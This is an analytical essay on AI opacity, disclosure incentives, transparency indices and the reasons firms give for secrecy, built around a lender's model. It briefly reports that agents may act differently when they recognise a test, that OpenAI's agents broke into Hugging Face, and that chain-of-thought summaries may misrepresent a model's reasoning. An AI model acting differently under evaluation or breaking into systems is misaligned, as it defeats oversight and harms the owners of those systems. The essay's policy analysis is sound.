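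The same conflict lies behind the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) describes this as a mathematical consequence of different arrest rates and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. Kroll still thinks the audit was valuable because it exposed a fairness problem nobody had noticed. Making the model readable would not remove the conflict, but ProPublica could detect it from scores and later arrests without knowing how COMPAS calculated the scores.

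### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll argues that it is a mistake to call any computer system inscrutable. People who do so focus on the mechanism, but it is more important to ask what the system is for and whether it does that job well. Whoever put the system into use must have had some grounds for deciding it was good enough, and an outsider can examine those grounds even if no one can follow the calculation.

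Some of the evidence comes from the design process. A reviewer can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know the finished system meets the requirements. The rest comes from observing the system's inputs and outputs, and what happens to people afterwards. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed applicants because their clothes correlate with income. Dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy, so a reviewer who learns that the model relies on clothing should reject it.

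Aircraft engineers already work this way, and passengers don't need each movement of the wing explained to them. The engineers begin with properties that must always hold, for example that a pilot's control moves the right part of the wing. They may then fit several motors to that part so that it still moves if one fails. They also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

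For similar reasons, Kroll opposes an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity. Explaining one decision doesn't reveal discrimination against a group, and a plausible explanation may make people more likely to believe a wrong answer. This argument undervalues what an explanation can do for the individual, since statistics about thousands of loans won't help an applicant find a mistake in her own record.

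Kroll accepts that it is generally hard to understand how models learned from data work internally, and that no audit is guaranteed to uncover everything a system does. He argues that organisations can still choose to build systems that can be checked, and that using a system without knowing whether it is adequate is malpractice. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, disagrees about the cause, arguing that part of the opacity is inherent in the size and complexity of modern models and would remain even with full access to the weights.

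But the two largely agree on the remedy. Tran points out that drug regulators relied on clinical trials, staged approval, monitoring after release and compensation for harm, without requiring a full account of how a medicine works. The comparison is encouraging for AI systems with a fixed task, but less so for systems whose users keep finding new uses for them.

### A loan model and a general-purpose agent

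An organisation can state the following facts about any model without explaining how it works internally. These facts are much more informative about the lender's model than about a general-purpose agent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes such an agent as a system that plans and acts by itself to accomplish complex tasks, for example by controlling a computer.

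| What the organisation can state | Loan model | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predict whether a borrower will default | Predict text, then score well on many training tasks, few of which match a particular user's job |
| Data | Records of past loans | Collections of text too large for anyone to check in full |
| Tests | Later loans that the model has not seen | A sample from an unlimited range of tasks |
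| Error rates | Defaults among approved borrowers, by group | A different rate for each kind of task |
| Results in use | Repayments, which arrive every month | Logs and incident reports, where the worst failures may be rare |

These facts are nearly enough for a regulator to judge the loan model. If 5% of 10,000 approved borrowers default, the margin of error is only about 0.4 percentage points, so the regulator can easily tell whether the lender has understated its risk. The main gap is that nobody can observe whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid. The applicant also needs a copy of her record and a counterfactual, and the lender can produce both without understanding the model's internal calculations. Only a guarantee about every possible application would require more, and the lender can sometimes provide that guarantee by choosing which inputs the model uses.

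The same facts are far from sufficient for the agent. If its maker runs 3,000 test tasks and sees no serious failure, the maker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. An agent that performs a million tasks a day could still fail seriously up to 1,000 times a day. The estimate also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, which is doubtful when users can ask for almost anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some combinations of individually safe requests can be unsafe, so testing requests one at a time may miss the danger.

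Anthropic's work with the Jacobian lens suggests that the agent may also behave differently when it represents a situation as a test. A loan model that receives only a table of figures has no comparable way to tell a test from a real application. Behavioural evidence is therefore weakest for the systems whose internal workings are hardest to explain, and Kroll's argument doesn't fully apply to them.

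The organisation can improve the evidence by giving the agent less to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points to many techniques for limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems that perform safety-critical functions, and notes that many tasks don't need the most capable model. The lender could let an agent draft refusal letters but give it no access to payments, and require an employee to approve each letter. The tests would then need to cover only letters. The lender could also state that the agent cannot move money, a claim that depends on the security of the payment system rather than on the agent's reasoning. Engineers can inspect that system and attack it to test it, but they would have to be thorough, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

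## Why firms that could disclose often do not

A lender can report its model's error rates without understanding how the model works, and companies already hold much of the information outsiders want. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that competition should bring most of this information into the open even if no law requires disclosure. Economists call this process unravelling.

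### How silence gives a firm away

Suppose the lender buys its credit model from one of four vendors. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the four models are worth 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 to the lender. Each vendor knows its own figure and can prove it with a test report.

If no vendor shows its report, the lender can't tell the models apart and will pay the average, 0.5, for any of them. The best vendor can show its report and charge 0.9 instead. The lender now knows that the other three are worth 0.37 on average, so the vendor with 0.6 shows its report too. The remaining two average 0.25, so the vendor with 0.4 has a reason to do the same. The last vendor gains nothing by showing its report, but the lender can work out its quality anyway, because any better vendor would have shown its own.

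If markets worked like this, disclosure laws would be largely unnecessary. The argument needs several assumptions, though:

- The vendor knows its model's quality, and the lender knows that it knows. Otherwise silence might only mean that nobody ran the tests.
- The vendor can prove the quality at no cost and can't fake the proof.
- The lender understands the report, notices when one is missing, and then assumes the worst.
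- A better report brings a higher price, and the vendor has no other reason to keep quiet.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the theory and evidence, addresses three key theoretical issues, one of which is why sellers don't disclose in this way.

### A cost of disclosure

Robert Verrecchia relaxed the second assumption in 1983 by making disclosure costly. The cost could be an auditor's fee, staff time, or the value of the information to a rival. Suppose this cost is c, measured on the same scale as quality, and many vendors have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let t be the quality below which vendors stay silent.

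1. Silent vendors have an average quality of t/2, so the lender pays them t/2.
2. A vendor of quality q that discloses earns q − c.
3. A vendor exactly at the threshold earns the same either way, so t − c = t/2.
4. Therefore t = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure | Vendors that stay silent | Price a silent vendor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except the very worst | 0 |
| 0.1 | One fifth | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Three fifths | 0.3 |
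| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

Even a modest disclosure cost therefore keeps many vendors silent, since the share that stays silent is twice the cost. The cost also makes silence harder to interpret. When c is 0.3, a fairly good vendor at 0.55 stays silent because it would earn only 0.25 by disclosing, and the lender can't distinguish it from a vendor at 0.05. A regulator who assumed that every silent firm was bad would often be wrong.

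In the model, a law requiring all vendors to disclose would bring a net benefit only if someone used the information, for example if the lender refused to deploy the worst AI models or the vendors improved them. Otherwise, the law would move money from bad vendors to good ones and add to the total spent on disclosure. The lender pays 0.5 on average whatever the vendors reveal, because overpayment for bad AI models offsets underpayment for good ones.

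### Buyers who can't read the report

The third assumption probably doesn't hold for most people who deal with AI. A bank can employ statisticians to read a validation report, but a loan applicant or a chatbot user usually can't. *Regulating Product Communication* gives the example of electronics makers, who typically have to spend heavily on sales training or advertising to convey an advanced product's quality to non-technical customers.

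A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose only a share s of buyers can understand a report or draw conclusions from its absence, and the rest pay 0.5 regardless. A vendor now gains from disclosure only among the first group, so the third line becomes s × (t − t/2) = c, and the threshold is

t = 2c ÷ s

When the cost of disclosure, c, is 0.1, a fifth of vendors stay silent if every buyer can read the report, but four fifths stay silent if only one buyer in four can. A firm that sells to the general public may therefore disclose much less than one that sells to experts, even if disclosure costs both the same.

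### Lawsuits and people who are not customers

A disclosure can also become evidence in court. A lender that publishes its refusal rates by race may invite a discrimination claim, and a chatbot company that lists its training texts may invite a copyright claim from the people who wrote them. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion in 2025. Firms face audit fees whether or not they have done anything wrong, but liability is a greater risk for those that have. Silence from fear of lawsuits is therefore a worse sign about a firm than silence to avoid audit fees. Companies also cite competition and the risk of people gaming their systems as reasons for secrecy.

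Only buyers can drive unravelling, and the person harmed by a model is often not the buyer. Courts choose COMPAS and use it to score defendants. In the nH Predict case, an insurer used the tool's forecasts, and any wrong denial harmed patients. A buyer that saves money on wrong denials has little reason to pay more for a vendor with fewer of them, so a vendor with an excellent record gains little by publishing it. Lowering the cost of disclosure would not fix this, which makes it the clearest case for requiring disclosure by law.

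### When full explanation might hurt customers

Would customers want everything explained even if explanations were free? Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, argue that sometimes they wouldn't, using a model of two competing firms. The firms could be two lenders. Apart from a constant, a customer's benefit from a lender is

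θ × q − p − t × (1 − ξ) × |x − e|

Here q is the quality of the lender's product, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is her loss from an explanation that doesn't suit her. The kind of explanation she needs is a point x on a line from 0 to 1, and the lender's method is a point e on the same line. One lender might use SHAP and the other LIME. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and t (no longer the silence threshold) is how much a poor fit bothers customers. At full explanation the last term is zero, because every customer gets everything she needs from either lender.

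Each lender first decides whether to explain, then sets its quality, q, which costs β × q², and then sets its price. A regulator may require both lenders to explain at a level it chooses, or set a level and let each lender choose between explaining at that level and not explaining. The regulator aims to maximise total welfare, meaning profits plus customers' benefits.

Full explanation is a problem because it removes a difference between the lenders. Suppose they use opposite methods and offer equal quality, which costs each lender $2 per customer, and t is $100. The model then gives a price of t × (1 − ξ).

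| Level of explanation | Price | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 | $8 |
| 96% | $4 | $2 |
| 98% | $2 | $0 |
| 100% | $0 | −$2 |

If a law required 100%, neither lender could charge enough to cover the cost of its quality, so both would leave the market and customers would lose the product. In this model, a mandate for full explanation fails when β × t is above 4/9, which means that quality is expensive or customers care a lot about explanations. In the example, β × t is about 0.69. When both lenders use the same method, the model has no stable outcome above a certain level, which is 64% in the example. This is better read as the model making no prediction there, although Mohammadi and colleagues count it as a way in which everyone may be worse off.

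The headline result is not a defence of opacity. In the paper's model, lenders that use different methods and compete mainly on explanations would choose an explanation level of 1 − 1/(36 × β × t) without regulation. That is 96% in the example and more than 93% wherever a full mandate would fail, so these firms withhold only a little, even though explanations cost them nothing. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that compulsory explanation, at a well-chosen level, generally leaves society better off than optional explanation, but has no extra benefit when β × t is small.

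The conclusions about leaving firms unregulated vary more between versions of the model. A simplified version, in which each lender can choose only between two prices and two qualities, suggests that an unregulated market may do better than a regulated one. The published version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2025), assumes a regulator who cares only about customers, and concludes that flexible rules beat both full transparency and no regulation. Davis explains in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, an announcement by the authors' university, that less than full explanation may push firms towards better products.

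The model favours transparency by assuming that explanations cost nothing, don't reduce accuracy, and don't help rivals or people who want to game the system. But other assumptions leave out most of what makes explanation valuable. Customers can already see the quality of each product, so they learn nothing about it from an explanation or from a firm's silence, and unravelling can't begin. Every customer also buys from one of the two firms, so nobody is refused a loan, even though that is the paper's running example. The model also leaves out applicants who use an explanation to find a mistake in their records, and regulators who use thousands of explanations to find discrimination. The paper gives a fair reason not to demand the last few per cent of explanation in a competitive market, but it has little bearing on a firm that explains almost nothing.

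### What AI companies disclose in practice

The best evidence on actual disclosure concerns the companies that build foundation models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored these companies three times in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested it, and 36 concern how people use it and the effects of that use. For example, a company gets a point if it discloses how much energy it took to build the model. The score measures only disclosure, so a company with a poor model could still score 100.

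The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The companies fell into three groups in 2025:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM scored 95 points for transparency, the highest score in any year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. It also reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks.

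The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers replaced or revised many indicators in 2025 and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised the standard for several. They also included four companies for the first time, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. IBM and Writer raised their scores considerably under the new criteria, so a high score was still possible.

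There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report of 13 October, still treats the 2025 results as the latest. Other evidence from 2026 is consistent with those results. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that developers release most models without their training code.

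### Testing the theories against the index

Pure unravelling clearly fails. The simplest example is the indicator for overlap between a model's training data and the tests its maker uses to show how good the model is. A model that has already seen the test questions will look better than it is, so a company with little overlap has an obvious reason to say so, which would make its rivals' silence look suspicious. Yet none of the 13 companies, not even IBM, disclosed the overlap adequately. Either measuring it costs them more than it is worth, or too few buyers ask about it.

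The evidence better supports the explanation that firms don't disclose because buyers can't understand a report. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) scored well above the rest as a group. On the indicators for data, computing power and other inputs, they earned about five times as many points on average as companies that sell to consumers or to both. Business customers have lawyers and engineers who can read such documents and ask for them before signing a contract. But four companies are a small sample, and Amazon is only in the middle group. The three leaders are also not competing to build the most capable models, so their secrets may be worth less to rivals.

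Companies also tend to publish their models' capabilities and say least about training data, computing power, usage and effects on society. This fits the point about people who are not customers, since ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water, which matter more to the neighbours of a data centre than to someone choosing a chatbot.

Fear of copying explains only part of why firms do not disclose more. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of their flagship models, which let anyone run them, yet scored only 30 on average. Weights do not fully reveal how a model was made, so a company that releases them may still want to protect its data and methods. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Fear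 of copying seems a weaker reason to withhold figures for water use, because it is harder to see what a rival would learn from them.

Disclosure can't have been burdensome in every case, either. In 2024, instead of collecting public information themselves, the researchers asked companies to fill in a report, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They hadn't bothered to publish it until somebody asked for it and was about to rank them. The effect wore off, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

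Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much it prioritises transparency, rather than pressures common to the whole industry. Changes in the scores over time support this conclusion. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-to-last by 2025. AI21 Labs went from 25 points to 66. These companies' customers and legal risks surely didn't change that much in two years, although the scoring criteria did.

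But a company's priorities depend partly on its incentives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five placed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain nothing from a very high one. If so, a public ranking can bring the worst performers up to the middle but will do little to move the most important companies beyond it.

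### What builders said about their employers

A score can't show why a company gave transparency high or low priority. An earlier study for the Mozilla Foundation, *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), surveyed 52 people who built AI systems and interviewed another seven. All the survey respondents worked on transparency, so they were probably more committed to it than their colleagues. Only 19 finished the survey, and some results are based on even fewer answers.

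Even in this group, people worked on transparency mainly to find faults in the model and make it more accurate, and much less to help the people affected by its decisions. Respondents said their leaders rarely made transparency a priority, and 21 of the 52 could advise on decisions about AI but not veto them. Respondents also saw a gap between the information they gave people and what they would recommend giving, so not knowing what outsiders need was not the whole problem.

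Some firms may have stayed silent because they didn't trust the explanations they could give. Of the 19 people who answered a question about tools for explaining a model's behaviour, 12 distrusted the results outright, and the other seven were sceptical or unsure. Unravelling depends on a firm having something true to disclose. A lender whose own engineers don't believe its SHAP values has a decent reason to leave them out of a letter, but that doesn't justify withholding its error rates.

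Legal compliance and audits came last among twelve possible motives. In early 2023 few laws required this kind of transparency, and the European Union had not yet adopted its AI Act, so the ranking does not show that laws have no influence on companies. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky attribute the low ranking partly to this lack of legal pressure. One builder told them that management put the business first and would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory.

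## Testing the reasons given for secrecy

Companies that withhold information about a model usually give one of three reasons: people would game the model, competitors would copy it, or criminals would misuse it. Each is sometimes true. But a good reason for withholding a model's weights may be a poor reason for withholding its error rates, so whether a reason holds depends on which information the company wants to protect.

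### Gaming

The argument is strongest in law enforcement. If a tax agency published its formula for choosing whom to audit, tax cheats could adjust their returns to avoid being selected.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, do not count honest responses to a disclosure as gaming. An applicant who reads the lender's formula and pays off her debts is not gaming it, and neither is one who corrects a mistake in her record. Their article, in the NYU Journal of Intellectual Property & Entertainment Law (2026), lists four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure can seriously increase gaming:

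1. The model relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know, which leaves room for undeserved results.
2. The disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change in ways that improve their chances.
3. The change is worth its cost to the person who makes it.
4. The change improves her result without making her more eligible or giving a truer picture of how eligible she already is.

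No credit model predicts repayment perfectly, so some undeserved loans are always possible. But suppose the lender reveals that each missed payment adds 0.4 to the score. An applicant can't undo the payments she missed last year. She can pay on time from now on, but that takes up to two years, and by then she really is a better risk. Cofone uses payment history as an example and says that in such cases, what a developer calls gaming is just compliance.

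The other facts on the lender's scoring card give mixed results:

| Fact on the card | Can she change it? | Is the change cheap? | Does it make her a better risk? | Gameable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | Only by paying on time from now on | No | Yes | No |
| Debts of 40% or more of income | Yes | Only if a relative covers them for a week | Not if the debts then return | Yes, by that route |
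| Other credit applications in the past six months | Yes, by waiting | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Bank account for ten years or more | No | – | – | No |

The lender can therefore justify keeping the line on recent credit applications secret, but not the whole card. It could also make the line on debts harder to game by checking debts over several months instead of on one day.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that accurate models are usually hard to game. A charity that wants employees devoted to community service could look for applicants who have volunteered for ten hours, which anyone can do in a week. If it looked for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, few people would do that just to get the job. Some accurate models are still easy to game because people can readily change what the model relies on. Police who arrested everyone at a gang's secret meeting place would rarely make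 a mistake until the gang learned that they knew the address and moved.

Computer scientists study gaming under the name strategic classification, modelling people who alter their data in response to a classifier and a designer who anticipates this. Publishing the classifier need not make its decisions less accurate. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 2 or less, and applicants who know the formula can lower their scores by up to 0.3 through cosmetic changes. If the lender keeps that cut-off, people with true scores of up to 2.3 will get loans. If it publishes a cut-off of 1.7 instead, everyone with a true score of 2 or less can reach it and nobody else can, so the lender approves the same people as it would if nobody gamed the formula.

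Applicants with true scores between 1.7 and 2 have to alter their records to get loans they deserve. Researchers call this social burden. Secrecy creates a different problem for the lender, which can't easily predict how applicants will behave without knowing what they believe about the formula.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) examines an option between secrecy and full disclosure. In its model, the designer publishes a set of possible classifiers and truthfully states that it will use one of them. People change their data only if this guarantees them a favourable decision under every classifier in the set. An employer might announce, for example, that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Applicants who are good at both have an advantage, because the others can't be sure of passing unless they improve at the subject they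 are weak in.

On artificial data built to illustrate the idea, a classifier that ignored gaming was right 62.9% of the time after people responded to it. A fully public classifier that accounted for gaming reached 88.4% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when people knew only that the classifier was one of two, and to 99.2% when it was one of three.

The researchers also used employment records from Alabama, with simulated responses. Accuracy rose as they permitted more ambiguity, then levelled off. For comparison, they trained a classifier for full disclosure and then blurred its published weights. Its accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than chance. Keeping only the cut-off secret can discourage gaming, but it can't raise the best achievable accuracy above what the designer would get from unaltered data.

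These results favour partial disclosure over complete secrecy, though the model is simplified. It measures accuracy against what people deserved before they changed anything, so a borrower who became reliable would count as having gamed the system. It also assumes that everyone prepares for the worst case, whereas some real applicants would take a chance.

Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret, gameable model is sometimes the best available, because one that is harder to game would cost too much. They also warn that richer or better-connected people may be better at exploiting a disclosure. In such cases, they suggest publishing the parts that nobody can game and showing the rest to an oversight body.

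### Copying by competitors

An explanation of a model's output contains information about the model, and a competitor may need very few explanations to copy a simple model. Suppose the lender tells the applicant in a letter that her three missed payments added 1.2 to her score and that debts of half her income added 1.0. Dividing 1.2 by 3 gives 0.4, and dividing 1.0 by 0.5 gives 2. Those are the formula's only two weights, so this one letter reveals the whole formula.

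SHAP values hide the weights of such a formula only slightly better, because each value is a weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average. Suppose two applicants have debts of 0.5 and 0.3 of their incomes, and their SHAP values for debt differ by 0.4. The weight for debt must be 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2. A rival lender would need only two applicants willing to share their letters. Each letter reveals much less about a large neural network, though a rival that collected enough letters could train its own model to imitate the network.

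Whether this danger justifies secrecy depends on the secrecy's purpose. Cofone and Strandburg explain that trade secrecy is socially useful because it lets innovators recover their investment before others copy the product. This protection is normally limited because competitors may invent the same thing independently or take the product apart to see how it works.

Neither limit works well for a decision model. Its decisions are spread across thousands of applicants, and often only the lender has the records needed to judge them. The lender can therefore keep the model secret for longer than its investment justifies, especially if it collected the data cheaply in the course of other business. A company that builds a model to order for a public agency has an even weaker claim to secrecy, because the agency is already paying for the work.

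The claim is strongest for an accurate commercial model, which probably cost a lot to build and would be worth copying. It is weak for an inaccurate model. It is weaker still for error rates, because a competitor who learns that the lender wrongly refuses 17% of creditworthy applicants is no closer to rebuilding the lender's model.

Copying is a more serious worry for a language model's chain of thought. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first series of models trained to reason at length, but hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. The company said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its reasoning freely, so OpenAI could not train the model to follow its content policies in the chain of thought. It did not want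 to show users reasoning produced without that training.

The competitive reason for secrecy has substance, because a model's reasoning text is clearly valuable to rivals. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed its full chain of thought. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning, and they became much better at mathematics. Soon afterwards, an academic team trained an Alibaba model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning text from a Google model, and reported that the result beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. The Alibaba model was already capable, so the reasoning text did not supply all of the ability.

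During 2025, Google and Anthropic also began to show summaries instead of their main models' full reasoning. Companies that release their models' weights can't hide the reasoning this way, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes. Users of a closed model who see only a summary have less evidence of how it reached its answer, because the summary may omit parts of the reasoning text, which may itself misrepresent the model's actual calculation.

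A company can hide reasoning text from rivals and still show it to others. Redwood Research's investigators, for example, had access to such text after the Hugging Face break-in. Fear of copying is therefore a fair reason not to publish the text, but not a reason to refuse it to an investigator bound to confidentiality.

Tran describes secrecy as a competitive asset and notes that open-source language models have trailed proprietary ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks. The gap doesn't show that secrecy produced the lead, because the companies with closed models may also have had more computing power.

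### Security and misuse

Tran reports that companies cite the risk of misuse. They argue that someone with a model's weights could retrain it to remove its safeguards, and that one system's source code could expose weaknesses in others. The argument about weights is hard to rebut for a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the weights once other people have copies. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration has recommended restricting access to certain weights if the government judges that the risks of wide availability sufficiently outweigh the benefits.

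Test results need to be separated into what is safe to publish and what is not. If a company finds that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, publishing the questions and answers would spread dangerous information. The company could still disclose that the model failed the test and how the company responded, and give the details to a government body that can check them.

Publishing a system's error rates usually doesn't help criminals. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing how a system's errors are distributed never raises a legitimate concern about gaming or trade secrets. This seems right for loans but too sweeping for systems that face an opponent. If a bank published how often its fraud detector misses each type of transaction, thieves would know which type to use. The bank could instead publish how many honest customers in each group it wrongly blocks, and give the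 miss rates by transaction type only to its regulator.

### Why a company is a poor judge of its own secrecy

Withholding information often serves both safety and profit, and outsiders can't tell from a refusal to disclose which motive was decisive. OpenAI, for example, presented its limited release of GPT-4 as a safety measure, but the restrictions also kept information from competitors.

Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but knows more and has interests of its own. A homeowner who hires a roofer has this problem if she can't tell whether the roof needed replacing.

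Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal whenever an organisation makes decisions that affect people's rights. They count private companies among the agents because laws on credit, jobs and housing require companies to avoid certain kinds of unfair decision. A company's interests can differ from the public's when it designs the model and when someone asks to see how well the model works.

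At the design stage, the lender pays for any improvement to its model, while the people it wrongly refuses suffer much of the harm from its mistakes. The lender also has a reason to concentrate on mistakes that somebody will notice. Its accounts show unpaid loans but not the good borrowers it turned away. When someone later asks for information, disclosure may bring the lender lawsuits and bad publicity, while most of the benefits go to other people.

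In one of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, Amazon trained a program for screening job applications on its past hiring, and the program put women at a disadvantage. A company with plenty of good applicants loses little when it rejects some of them, so it has little reason to look for such mistakes. In another example, police departments that bought PredPol, a crime-prediction program, would complain if it missed a crime but not if it raised a false alarm. Cofone and Strandburg cite false-alarm rates of 99.4% to 99.9%, depending on the type of crime.

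A lender might object that it works for its shareholders, and that obeying the law doesn't make it the public's agent. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that people disagree about how far such duties extend. But their argument works whether or not the lender is called an agent, provided that it knows more about its mistakes than outsiders do and suffers less from them. This is a good reason for somebody else to check the lender's claims about gaming or copying, though those claims may still be true.

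### From error rates to further disclosure

A regulator can't investigate every model in depth, so Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with cheap information and asking for more only where it suggests a problem. Their starting point is the error profile, which shows how a system's mistakes are distributed across types of error and groups of people. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company discloses how many people in each group it approved and refused, along with the error profile and how it calculated or estimated it.
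2. A regulator or court looks for warning signs. These include many mistakes of both kinds, far more wrong refusals than wrong approvals (or the reverse), and more mistakes for one group than another.
3. A warning sign creates a rebuttable presumption, which means that the company has to disclose more unless it can justify the pattern.
4. If the justification is inadequate, the company discloses further details in stages, to an audience chosen to limit gaming and copying.

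There may be a good reason for a model to make more errors of one kind than another. Criminal courts would rather let ten guilty people go free than punish one innocent person. A food-aid programme should probably feed some families that don't qualify if the alternative is to turn away hungry ones. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore compare the balance of a model's errors with the balance society wants, which isn't always equal.

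The lender would have to explain why its model wrongly refused 40% of creditworthy applicants in group A but 17% in group B. Wrong refusals and wrong approvals together came to 400 among 1,000 applicants in group A and 240 among 1,000 in group B.

The lender can answer with Chouldechova's identity, since the two groups default at different rates. The regulator could accept this and still ask whether the lender had less data on group A, or whether better inputs would reduce the mistakes in both groups.

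Cofone and Strandburg call such disparities "highly suggestive" of a principal-agent problem, and give COMPAS as an example. That claim is too strong when the groups differ in the outcome the model predicts, because even a conscientious lender's imperfect model would probably produce a disparity. Regulators could reasonably use Cofone and Strandburg's presumption to decide whom to question, but it would be unfair to treat it as evidence of wrongdoing.

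How much more the company should disclose depends on how accurate the model is. If it is accurate for every group, there is little need to hold the company to account, and concerns about copying can carry more weight. If it is inaccurate for everyone, Cofone and Strandburg would usually require extensive disclosure. They see little danger of gaming in that case because so many of the people the model refuses deserved approval. Moderately accurate models are the hardest cases because gaming and copying are sometimes real risks.

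They also match the kind of information to the audience, roughly as follows:

| Information | What it helps outsiders to check | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes by group and the error profile | Whether anything needs investigating | The public |
| A general description, intended uses and plans for monitoring | Whether the company uses the model for the job it was built for | The public |
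| Sources of the training data and the groups they cover | Whether the data leave some people out | Usually the public |
| Code with the sensitive parts removed | How the system handles its inputs | Auditors and other experts |
| The full code, data and model | Whether the reported results are correct, and what causes the errors | Auditors bound to confidentiality, an expert agency, or a court |

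A general description is the safest disclosure for the company but also the least informative. For example, an employer's statement that its hiring model applies a principle of fairness doesn't show whether the training data favoured one group. For the most sensitive material, a court can issue a protective order limiting who may see it, or a judge can examine it in private.

Companies may object that error profiles are expensive to calculate. Cofone and Strandburg reply that developers already collect test data and measure performance, so they are best placed to do this.

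A more serious objection is that a company may not know its errors. The lender, for example, doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg respond that a company with no error profile for an important model has failed a minimum standard, and that it can at least count approvals and refusals in each group. Those counts are weak evidence on their own, because the groups may differ in how often they repay. But the lender could have experts closely review a sample of refusals, or approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see who repays.

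The people who check the company may also have conflicts of interest. An auditor that depends on the company for work has a reason to please it, and an agency may grow too close to the industry it oversees. Cofone and Strandburg admit that no solution is perfect, but they suggest paying attention to how auditors are funded. They also concede that error profiles fit yes-or-no decisions best. Chatbots and agents would need other measures, such as consistent bias in one direction, which the article mentions but does not develop.

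### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The nH Predict case shows what can happen when a company has no duty to disclose anything until somebody sues. UnitedHealth used the nH Predict tool to forecast how long its Medicare Advantage patients would need care. Medicare Advantage is a programme in which private insurers run health plans for older Americans.

The families of two deceased patients filed the lawsuit in 2023, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They claim that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the nH Predict tool to deny care that their insurance agreements covered. Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), states that the judge dismissed several state-law claims but let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth has replied that nH Predict is a guide that supports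 patients' care, and that the company makes coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan.

Cofone cites an investigation by the news site STAT that bears on this reply. It found that managers set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, the tool all but determined when coverage ended, however the company described it. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff had more freedom in individual cases.

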